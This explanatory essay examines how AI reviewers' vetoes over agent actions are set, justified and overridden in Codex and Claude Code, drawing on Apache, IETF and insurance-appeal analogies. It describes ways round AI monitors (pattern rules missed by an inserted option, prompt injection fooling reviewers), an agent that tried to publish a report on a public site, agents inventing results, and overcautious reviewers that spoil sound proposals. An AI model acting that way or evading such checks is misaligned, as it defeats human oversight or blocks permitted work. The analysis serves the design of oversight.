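The Apache Software Foundation is a nonprofit whose volunteers develop free software. A proposed change to a project's code normally needs three votes in favour and none against. A vote against is a veto that nobody can override, though the voter can withdraw it. But the veto counts only if the voter gives a technical justification, for example that the change opens a security hole or slows the program down.

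Apache does not allow anyone to veto a release, the version of a program that it publishes for general use. A release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. The likely reason for barring vetoes is that vetoing a release would hold up the whole project, whereas vetoing a code change holds up only one proposal, which its author can revise. The rule carries some risk, because a flawed release reaches many more people than a flawed change to working code, which developers can reverse the next day. In practice, volunteers usually cancel the release vote if somebody finds a serious problem.

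The rule's weak point is who judges the justification. Any technical-sounding sentence will do if nobody judges it, but a person with the power to reject reasons can use it to overrule vetoes. The Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, an old rulebook from one project, let the chair declare a veto invalid if its reason was invalid, which comes close to giving the chair an override.

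### The IETF's list of reasons

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Working groups draft them, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) decides whether to publish them. Each IESG member, called an area director, oversees a field such as security or routing. Any area director can block a draft by entering a position called DISCUSS, with a written explanation.

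The directors need some latitude and some restraint. According to the IESG's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022), they review 7 to 14 documents every two weeks, totaling about 200 to 400 pages, and are nearly always reading each one for the first time. A new reader notices things the drafting group no longer sees but doesn't know the document's history, and the IESG concedes that directors are sometimes wrong.

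The group therefore publishes a list of what does and does not justify a DISCUSS, which dates from 2014 and is still an active IESG statement. A director may block a draft that nobody could implement as written, that would create serious security holes, that would damage the internet if widely used, or that the IETF as a whole does not support. A director may not block a draft because of its style, a preference for a different but equally sound design, or an outside reviewer's complaint that the director can't defend. The list also rules out the "IOU" DISCUSS, in which a director senses a problem and promises to explain it later.

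Another exclusion covers a director's new objections to unchanged text they have already reviewed, because a reviewer can find something different on every reading. This rule would stop the second model on the server if it kept asking for one more check after each answer from the agent.

The list does not demand proof. It describes its grounds as examples, and a director can enter a DISCUSS just because they think the matter needs talking about. *Re: "Discuss" criteria* (2006), a mailing-list message about an early draft of the list, asked that every DISCUSS state what would clear it. The IETF's guide for directors now tells them to make their reasons actionable and recommends suggesting a fix. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduced the list and proposed giving the wider IETF community control over it, because the people who cast the vetoes currently also decide what counts as a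 good reason for one.

Most disputes end when the authors revise the draft or the director backs down. If neither happens, *Ballot Procedures for Documents* (IESG, 2025) sets out two ways past the block. In one, the group approves a draft that comes back to a second meeting with only one DISCUSS against it, provided no other director has written in support of that DISCUSS. This checks, with little effort, whether at least one informed colleague shares the reason for the veto. The test would be much weaker for AI reviewers with similar training, because one might well support another's mistake.

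If the group is still deadlocked, its chair can order every director to read the draft and vote yes or no. Approval takes two-thirds of the directors, with no more than two against. The second condition is much stricter. Nottingham's text puts two-thirds at nine votes, which implies a group of 13. If all 13 vote, three votes against defeat the draft, so an override takes 11 votes, or 85%.

### Checking the reasons by machine

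A director has to spend time writing a DISCUSS that colleagues will read, but a model can produce a plausible reason for anything in a second. Requiring an AI reviewer to justify its vetoes therefore achieves little unless something checks the justifications. Fuad Ali's *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested a rule under which ordinary code checks them. Its reviewer replaces the proposer's decision with its own, whereas a veto only stops a decision, so the results don't apply directly to vetoes.

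In Ali's tasks, the proposer chose one of seven options and a reviewing model examined the choice. The choice had to be the best overall among the options that met a fixed constraint. In 96 tasks the options were policies. Seven imaginary parties each had a preferred policy, and the choice could not be too far from what one protected party wanted. In another 96 tasks the options were bundles of public projects, which had to stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group.

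Ali gave the reviewer three versions of each task. In one the proposal was the best option, in another it broke the constraint, and in the third it met the constraint but was not the best option. The reviewer returned a record containing the relevant figures, a judgement on whether the proposal broke the constraint, and a recommended option. Ali then applied two rules to the same record. Under broad authority, the recommendation became the decision. Under the evidence gate, it became the decision only if the record correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the replacement met it. Because the reviewer's answer was the same under both rules, any difference in outcome comes from the rule.

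The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two small models that anyone can download. The table converts Ali's percentages into numbers of proposals out of 96.

| Task | Reviewer | Best proposals spoiled under broad authority | Best proposals spoiled under the gate | Improvements the gate forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Policies | Mistral | 85 | 0 | 6 |
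| Public projects | Qwen | 57 | 0 | 49 |
| Public projects | Mistral | 39 | 0 | 84 |

The direction of these results was certain in advance, because the gate can neither spoil nor improve a proposal that breaks no constraint. Ali measures the size of each effect. Both models spoiled 85 of 96 correct policy proposals, or 88.5%, when their decisions were final. On the public projects, the gate prevented 84 of Mistral's improvements, a loss of 87.5 percentage points. When proposals did break the constraint, the models found the best option equally often under both rules, except that Qwen found it two fewer times out of 96 with the gate on the public projects. So requiring proof of a violation lost little on these proposals when the proof was in a table in front of the reviewer.

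Which rule is better depends on how often the proposer is right. For Mistral on the public projects, leaving violations aside, the gate does better than broad review only if more than 68.3% of proposals are already the best option. At that rate, the 40.6 points the gate protects when the proposal is right balance the 87.5 it loses when the proposal is wrong. For Qwen on the policies, the threshold is only 2.3%. When the two models made their own policy proposals, Qwen chose the best option in 8 of 96 tasks and Mistral in 4. After broad review by the same model, Qwen had 3 and Mistral had 6, even though Mistral's review spoiled all 4 of its original successes. With the gate, Qwen had 9 and Mistral still had 4.

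Having to recommend an option every time may have pushed the reviewer to change proposals, so Ali reran 48 of the policy tasks and let the reviewer retain the proposal, replace it or escalate the decision. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 that it could have improved and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral repaired 47 of the 48 violations, but it also replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the constraint. Neither model escalated any cases.

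### What follows for a veto

If these reviewers had held vetoes, a mistaken objection would have stopped a good proposal without replacing it with a worse one. That is a smaller harm, but 85 objections to 96 sound proposals would still have brought work to a halt. The second test also suggests that a small model's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on how its instructions describe the choice. Given the option to retain a proposal, Qwen stopped making mistaken replacements, while Mistral began replacing every sound proposal.

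Requiring proof for a veto makes justified objections fail when the reviewer can't prove them, though it doesn't forfeit improvements, since a veto can't improve anything. On the server, the reviewer can prove that the instruction did not name any owner, because that is in the user's message. It can't prove that another team needs the files, because it doesn't see the results of the agent's commands. If only the second ground counted, the deletion would go ahead. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch faced the same problem once they had to show that it was unsafe.

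One solution is to give an unproven objection a smaller effect instead of none. The reviewer could block the action outright if it can point to a broken rule, and otherwise hold the command until a person or a second reviewer has looked at it. Ali suggests something similar but did not test it. The experiment covers two small models choosing from short lists with known right answers, and commands on a real server are harder to score. Ali also notes that a gate whose list of duties omits something important will reliably protect the wrong decisions.

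### Which vetoes do AI companies put beyond override?

Some vetoes don't have to be justified and cannot be lifted by anyone. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a reviewing model replaces permission prompts, Anthropic distinguishes soft denies from hard denies. Soft denies cover actions such as deploying software to the public or overwriting a project's shared history. The user can lift one with a message that describes the exact action, but "clean up the repo" is too general. A hard deny holds whatever the user asks. The only built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to outsiders.

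The hard deny is absolute only within auto mode. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that a user who wants to carry out a denied action has to leave the mode or run the command by hand. Users can also replace the built-in list in their settings, which removes the exfiltration rule unless they copy it over. An organisation can centrally set entries that its developers can't remove.

Claude Code also has permission rules that block commands matching a fixed pattern. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply before the reviewing model sees the command, and neither the model nor the user's request can override them. Anthropic notes elsewhere that they hold even in the mode that bypasses other permission checks. No argument can change what a fixed pattern blocks, but it catches only the wording it describes. For example, a similar rule that asks for approval before any command beginning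 with "git push" misses the command if an option is inserted between the two words.

According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, Codex's default policy rates actions as low, medium, high or critical, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. It can approve a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation and no specific rule forbids it. OpenAI wants to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, hunting for passwords, weakening security broadly or permanently, and destroying data when there is a significant risk that it can't be recovered. Even if the user approves a retry, the reviewer can still refuse when the policy doesn't let users override that class of denial.

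| Rule | If the user asks for exactly this action | How the user can still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission deny rule | Blocked in every mode | Change the rule, unless the organisation set it |
| Claude Code, hard deny | Blocked in auto mode | Leave auto mode, or run the command by hand |
| Claude Code, soft deny | Allowed | Ask for it specifically |
| Codex, critical action | Denied | Switch to full access, or run the command by hand |
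| Codex, high-risk action | Allowed with enough authorisation, if no rule forbids it | Authorise it |

In Codex, the reviewer's own rating decides whether the user can override its veto, so the user has no appeal if the reviewer wrongly rates a sensible command as critical. Claude Code's reviewer also has to recognise exfiltration, which depends on which destinations it trusts. By default it trusts only the agent's working folder and the repositories linked to that project, and it treats any other destination as a possible leak until someone lists it as trusted.

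### The case for absolute vetoes

The argument from irreversible harm rests on the premise that some actions can't be undone. Exfiltration is a good example, since a company can cancel a leaked password but can't make leaked customer records private again. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Deletion is a weaker example, because an archive copy makes it reversible.

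A second premise is that wrongly blocking such an action does little harm by comparison. This is often true in Claude Code, because the hard deny stops only the agent, and the user can still send the data by hand in a minute. It is less true when an agent works overnight with no user present.

But even if both premises hold, they don't explain why the reviewer should ignore an explicit request. By the formula in an earlier section, a very high cost ratio requires very strong evidence, and an instruction from the owner of the data is much stronger evidence than a few panel votes. The case for an absolute veto therefore also depends on the premise that the owner's apparent approval may not be genuine.

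There are good reasons to put some vetoes beyond override. An attacker can hide instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved, and that users sometimes approve commands they don't understand. If no approval can lift the veto, an attacker gains nothing by forging an approval.

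The attacker can still target the settings, so Claude Code's reviewer ignores rules in a project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions. An absolute veto also doesn't protect a user whom the attacker has fooled. The text that would have persuaded her to click "approve" can tell her to leave auto mode or paste the command herself. The extra step gives her another chance to notice, but we can only guess how much that helps. In the hospital trials, a nearly hard stop changed many doctors' minds and a compulsory response changed almost none, and pasting a command is somewhere between the two.

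### The case against

The first argument against absolute vetoes is that some will be wrong and nothing can correct them. Reviewers do make mistakes, but the second claim is doubtful, because in both products a user who is present can act outside the reviewer's control. A developer whose organisation has fixed the rule centrally has to ask an administrator to change it, which is in effect an appeal, though probably a slow one.

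The objection is strongest when waiting also does irreversible harm. Suppose the disk in the shared server is failing at night, when the agent has nobody to ask, and the agent tries to copy the old files to an outside backup service. If the service isn't on the trusted list, the reviewer sees a large transfer of company data to an unknown service and blocks it, and by morning the files are gone. A rule that treats inaction as safe is wrong here.

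The second argument is that people who can't get past a reviewer stop using it. Users readily avoid permission checks. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses them. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to let certain commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of people at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

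These figures describe users escaping frequent requests for approval, most of them about harmless commands, so they don't show that absolute vetoes drive people away. Anthropic made auto mode the default partly to remove that pressure. A user who meets a hard deny once a year has little reason to switch it off.

Even so, a few departures can outweigh the benefit, because someone who leaves gives up protection against every kind of harm. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of every 100 harmful actions, and 16 of those 80 are leaks. If users can override its vetoes, they mistakenly approve four of the 16 leaks, so the reviewer stops 76 harmful actions. If users cannot override vetoes of leaks, the reviewer stops all 80 for those who stay and none for those who leave. The absolute veto then does more harm than good if it drives away more than one user in 20.

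An organisation can set deny rules that apply in every mode, so employees cannot avoid them by switching modes. Employees who find those rules unbearable may instead run the agent on a personal laptop, where the organisation has no reviewer.

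## What do AI agent systems do now when a reviewer blocks an action?

Few vetoes in Codex and Claude Code are absolute. After an ordinary block, the agent can look for another way to do the task, the user can approve the action, or the program can stop the agent if the reviewer has blocked it too often. The two products handle these steps differently.

### Codex

Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and normally keeps it off the network. It needs approval for anything outside those limits. Suppose the old files on the shared server lie outside the folders it may change. As OpenAI described the process in May 2026, the deletion would go through these steps:

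1. Codex asks to run the delete command outside the sandbox. The program sends the request to Auto-review, a second Codex agent, instead of to the user.
2. The reviewer receives the exact command and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and the results of earlier commands. It can also look things up, such as who owns a folder, though it rarely does.
3. The reviewer approves or denies the command and gives a reason.
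4. After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It has to find a materially safer action or stop and ask the user.
5. The user can pick one of the last ten denied actions and approve it for one retry.
6. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can still deny it, with a note that the user approved this exact action.

The user's approval is therefore strong evidence for the reviewer to weigh, but it does not apply to similar commands later. The reviewer also receives the results of earlier commands, so a file listing that showed another team's name could settle the question on the server. Claude Code's reviewer would not receive that listing.

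Codex also has a denial limit. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, within one turn (the agent's work between two messages from the user), Codex interrupts the turn and shows a warning. An approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit catches denials spread among approvals. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it received. At that rate, 50 reviews would contain half a denial on average, so ten is a clear sign that something is wrong. Either the agent keeps requesting something it should not do, or the reviewer lacks a fact it needs.

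OpenAI may have changed these limits since May. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review. The release notes from October 29 to November 18, collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list work on the reviewer but no change to the limits.

### Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies its fixed permission rules, then lets through most file reads and edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks actions that permanently destroy files that existed before the session, so the server deletion would need specific approval. After a block, the agent usually receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", and looks for a safer way to continue.

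A user can mark a blocked action for retry in a list of recent denials, and Claude Code then notifies the agent that it may try again. The user can also approve the exact action in a message. A message such as "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is too general because it does not name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing permission.

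Users can also create vetoes this way. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks every push until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent judges that the time has come. But the classifier looks for such instructions in the conversation at each check, so a ban can be lost when the program condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for any ban that has to hold.

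Users can't change the denial limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When a session reaches the limit, auto mode pauses until the user approves an action. The 20 blocks are counted over the whole session, whereas Codex drops old denials from its window of 50. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the actions it reviewed, as in Anthropic's tests, 5,000 reviewed actions would produce 20 false blocks on average. A long enough session could therefore reach the limit through false blocks alone.

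In Anthropic's original design, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. By late November 2026, Anthropic had changed this so that the blocked action still did not run, but the agent kept working. This is an improvement for someone who leaves an agent working overnight, because one obstacle no longer ends the night's work.

The drawback is that the limit no longer has any effect in an unattended run, since the twentieth block is treated the same as the first. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, as it did in one of Anthropic's tests, and judges each attempt independently. It would let through at least one of three harmful attempts 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 84% of the time. These figures are too high because real attempts are not independent, and the classifier will probably block the same command for the same reason each time. Still, each retry is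 another chance for the classifier to miss a harmful action, so a limit on the number of attempts is useful even with a good reviewer.

Claude Code also denies an action if Anthropic's servers are reviewing the session and return no verdict, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row. When the main agent gives part of a task to a second agent, the classifier reviews the finished work, but an objection only adds a warning to the report.

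| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Requests to go outside the sandbox | Most actions other than file reads and edits in the working folder |
| What the agent receives after a block | A written reason and an instruction to find a safer action | Usually the name of the rule |
| Denial limit | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50, in one turn | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |
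| At the limit, with a user present | The turn stops | The user decides on each action until one is approved |
| At the limit, with nobody present | The turn stops | The action does not run and the agent continues |
| How a user gets past a block | One retry of the exact action, reviewed again | A specific message, a marked retry or, at the limit, a click |

### How often the reviewers are right

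OpenAI's snapshot, published on April 30, 2026, came from the company's own use of Codex, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that its ratios depend on the kind of work. They do not report whether the seven denials were justified. In the four cases where Codex found a safer path, the block caused little disruption, but the original command may already have been safe.

The company tested safety on artificial cases because truly dangerous actions are rare in its own work. The reviewer, a version of GPT-5.4, denied 90.3% of cases in which the agent went further than the user had asked, for example by making an irreversible change.

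Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic measured its classifier's false-alarm rate at 0.4% and its miss rate at 17%. The miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Both rates may also differ in the current product, because the tested classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the usual choice is now Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

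In these mistakes, the classifier raised the right objection but then overrode it because of an approval the user had never given. Codex's retry procedure avoids part of this problem because the user selects a particular denied command, which makes clear which one they mean. However, Codex's reviewer also checks the user's messages for signs of consent before it denies anything, so it could make the same mistake at that stage.

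### What the test of 1,053 people implies for escalation

A denial limit passes the decision to a person on the assumption that the person will judge better than the reviewer. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%, which casts doubt on that assumption. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so we can calculate how often both, only one, or neither stopped a dangerous command.

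| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had decided every case that the classifier blocked, they would have overturned 800 of its 937 justified vetoes, and the testers and classifier together would have stopped only 13% of the dangerous commands. If the testers had instead checked the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught six of the 116 dangerous ones it missed.

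Under the formula for combining votes, a user's approval is weak evidence that a command is sound. The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of all commands, so an approval multiplies the odds that a command is sound by only about 1.1. A vote from a panel member who is right 80% of the time multiplies them by four. The comparison is rough because it mixes testers with real users, but a more careful calculation would hardly make an approval strong evidence.

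The testers saw the dangerous command among routine ones, with no sign that anything had objected to it. Someone who gets a prompt after three blocks might check more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, but this may be because a plan is easier to disagree with. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Escalation is more likely to help if the person receives the reviewer's reason and has time to check it, as the administrator would by opening the files.

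The 89% figure warrants caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The experiment also included only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The false-alarm rate, which shows that the classifier doesn't block everything, comes from a different set of data.

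Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

### A committee and a quorum

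Codex and Claude Code each leave the verdict to one reviewer at a time. Some research systems count votes instead. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a group of agents that runs computer simulations of materials. Two copies of GPT-5 review each piece of work, and each copy votes "pass", "concern" (a possible problem), "reject" (a definite error) or "malicious" (the agent knows it has failed and is inventing results).

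One "malicious" vote fails the work, and one "reject" vote sends it back for revision. Concerns send it back only if more than half of the reviewers raise them, which with two reviewers means both. So a reviewer can block alone when sure of an error but needs a colleague to agree when only suspecting one. This is a sensible way to take some account of reviewers' confidence without numerical estimates.

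The agent doing the work gets two rounds with the committee. If the second round ends without a pass, the task fails, and the program normally restarts it once with the agent's memory wiped. If the task fails again, the agent in charge of the whole project receives a summary of the objections and decides what to do next. It can reorganise the work, but under the rules it has no vote to overrule the committee.

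Adding the committee raised the share of correct simulation scripts from 72% to 95% on one task and from 19% to 34% on a harder one. However, Park and colleagues allowed ten restarts in those tests instead of the usual one, so the committee had more chances to filter out bad work than it would in normal use. Among runs that reached the final stage of a longer task, the share that ended with a plausible but wrong answer fell from 17.8% to 7.5%. Park and colleagues did not compare one reviewer with two. Since two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, the second reviewer may have added little.

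*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a quorum, a minimum number of approvals, for changes to cloud computing systems. Seven evaluators of five kinds examine each proposal. Two apply written policy, two check what else depends on the resource, one assesses risk, one simulates the change and one passes the case to a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. For protected resources, the dependency evaluators and the human reviewer each hold a veto that the others cannot outvote.

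The rule rejects a proposal if someone with a veto objects or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit. If neither has happened and there are enough approvals, it approves the proposal. Otherwise it escalates. Suppose the server deletion counts as high-risk, two rejections are enough to stop it, and the evaluators split into three approvals, one rejection and three abstentions. The case goes to the administrator because neither the approvals nor the rejections are enough to decide it. Under a simple majority of the votes cast, the deletion would have gone ahead.

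Requiring different kinds of evaluator is a practical way to reduce shared errors, because an evaluator that checks ownership records is unlikely to fail in the same way as one that reads policy. The approval thresholds are less reassuring, since three out of seven is a minority and four is a bare majority. The protection therefore depends heavily on the limit on rejections and on the vetoes. He and Yu do not explain how they chose three and four.

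In their test, the system blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests in an artificial workload of 10,000, while a policy check alone let 336 through. As He and Yu acknowledge, the result shows that the software enforces its rules, because they designed the unsafe requests around failures that the rules cover. They report no false-alarm rate for the other 7,600 requests. In a separate test without the quorum, a single evaluator would have let through 61 of 200 cases in which evaluators returned malformed answers.

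### When does a rejection help?

A rejection is useful only if the reviewer objects to the right things. Tanveer (2026) tested this in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* by pairing one proposer with three different reviewers. The proposer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer without knowing the solution, and the proposer could revise each rejected answer once. The reviewers were the same Gemini model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

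| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model reviewing its own answers caught the most errors but helped less than gpt-oss-20b, because it also rejected a third of the correct answers. Its six-point gain could easily be due to chance. The weakest reviewer approved almost everything, changed no answers and doubled the cost.

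The proposer could ignore rejections, which prevented much of the harm from mistaken ones. The same-model reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, and the proposer kept 15 and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had given up all 18, the score would have been 43, well below the score without a reviewer. A true veto would have blocked all 18 until something overruled it.

These rates also show how hard each reviewer should be to overrule. The same-model reviewer was 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, so its veto should divide the odds that an answer is right by 2.5. One vote for the answer from an independent panel member who is right 80% of the time would outweigh that veto. For gpt-oss-20b the ratio was about 29, so outweighing its veto would take three such votes, but that ratio is based on one false rejection and could be far off.

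The study is a small pilot with a single proposer. It can't separate the reviewer's ability from the benefit of using a different company's model, because gpt-oss-20b differed from the proposer in both respects. The provider's limits also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so the model may catch more errors than the table shows.

A larger experiment on customer-service agents supports the finding about ability. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a reviewer called the Director, which checks only actions that change something, such as placing an order. The Director can pass an action, send it back for revision or abort it. The experiment used six small open models as agents on two kinds of task, retail and airline. In all 12 combinations, the agents completed more tasks when the Director was the stronger GPT-5.1 than when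 it was the agent's own model. One agent completed 58.8% of the retail tasks with GPT-5.1 as the Director and 52.9% with its own model.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came only from consulting a stronger model. When GPT-5.1 rewrote the agent's notes at the same points but raised no objection, the gain was much smaller. The agents apparently needed to be told that their plan was wrong. However, in 94% of the retail runs that the Director aborted, the agent had already carried out at least one wrong action.

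Stricter instructions made the Director abort more often. In the retail tasks, a larger share of the actions that went ahead were correct, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In the airline tasks, actions were also most accurate at the strictest setting, but the agent completed the most tasks at a middle setting. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single level of strictness suits every kind of work.

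### What these systems lack

None of these systems derives its threshold from measured error rates. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no calculation behind their limits of three, ten and 20 denials, and Paimon's rule of one half for concerns has no derivation either. He and Yu's quorum rightly rises with risk, but nothing shows that one extra approval is the right amount. Yang and colleagues come closest because they measured the downsides of different levels of strictness.

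The denial limits also don't depend on what the reviewer objected to. Three blocked attempts to install a harmless program count the same as three attempts to delete another team's files. A better rule would use the catch rate and false-alarm rate that Anthropic has already measured for its classifier. It would also need both rates for each kind of action, an estimate of how much worse a missed harm is than a false block, and a measure of how well the person who makes the final decision judges these actions.

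Neither product sends appeals to a different model, although a second opinion from another company's model would cost little when as few as seven in 10,000 actions are denied. In Claude Code, the user's message goes back to the same classifier, whose most common mistake in Anthropic's tests was misjudging what users had agreed to.

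## How can one tell that a threshold is set wrong?

If nobody has measured a reviewer's error rates, the obvious sign that its vetoes are too hard or too easy to overrule is how often somebody overrules them. OpenAI tracks user overrides of Codex's reviewer, according to Trębacz and colleagues, but the override rate is easier to collect than to interpret.

A low override rate may mean that the reviewer is usually right, that appeals are hopeless, or that proposers have given up. A high rate may mean that the reviewer is poor, or that the panel sides with the proposer whatever the reviewer finds. Congress has overridden about 7% of the vetoes it could override, and Kentucky's legislature overrode 94% in one session, but one cannot tell from either figure how many of the vetoes were sound.

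### Insurers' denials

Health insurance has unusually good figures on appeals. Private Medicare Advantage plans cover about half of the older Americans in the public Medicare programme. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, so the patient's doctor is a proposer and the insurer a reviewer with a veto. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024 in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

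Appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if everyone with a good case appealed, to nearly 98%, if everyone who didn't appeal also had a good case. Even a successful appeal doesn't prove a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document.

Regrading a random sample of refusals gives a much better estimate of how many were wrong than the reversal rate on appeal does. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's inspector general drew a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file and doctors read some of them. They concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. Yet insurers had reversed about 75% of the refusals that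 people appealed in 2014–2016. The years differ and some appeals supply missing documents, but much of the gap probably arises because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

Appeals also left many mistakes in place. Insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal. If 13% of the refusals were wrong, there were about 195,000 mistakes, and appeals corrected fewer than half of them.

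Sometimes the reversal rate is high enough to suggest that the reviewer is at fault. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that 19 insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals of nursing-facility stays in June 2024. Patients had appealed only 18% of all such refusals, and the inspector general was concerned about the rest.

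Appeal rules also affect the reversal rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds, which may lead insurers to review the first appeal more carefully.

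The share of requests that a reviewer blocks is no easier to read, because it depends on what people have to submit.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share refused | Refusals per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |

Judged by refusal rate, UnitedHealth looks three times as strict as Elevance, but their members received about the same number of refusals. Some insurers also exempt doctors from review if their requests are nearly always approved. The remaining requests come from doctors with weaker approval records, so the refusal rate rises even if the reviewers have not changed.

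### Why contested cases may split evenly

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that lawsuits that reach trial are an unrepresentative sample of all disputes, and that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of them whatever the law is. Klerman and Lee set out the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Each case is a point on a line, as is the legal standard, and the plaintiff wins only if the case lies to the right of the standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the case's position with some error. They settle unless the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the extra cost of a trial, measured as a share of the money at stake.

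Suppose that extra cost is 20%. The plaintiff places the case at the standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation (a typical error) to the left. The plaintiff then puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 50%, and the defendant puts it at 16%. The 34-point gap is larger than the extra cost, so they go to trial. If both placed the case two standard deviations further left, they would disagree just as much about the facts, but their estimates of that chance would be about 2% and 0.1%, and they would settle.

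Close cases are the ones that reach trial. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the tried cases cluster around the legal standard, with about as many on one side as on the other, so plaintiffs win about half. If the standard changes, the cases that reach trial shift with it and the win rate stays the same.

The success rate of appeals may not show whether a reviewer's veto threshold is set wrong. Suppose one reviewer blocks any deletion with more than a 1% chance of destroying needed files, and another blocks only those above 10%. If proposers appeal only the vetoes closest to the threshold, and the appeal body uses the same threshold as the reviewer, about half of the appeals will succeed in both cases.

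There is strong evidence that contested cases are unrepresentative. Studdert and Mello had experts read medical malpractice files, including those of settled claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that did not. But there was little sign of selection in confidential records from New York City, where settlements closely matched the expected value of trial awards.

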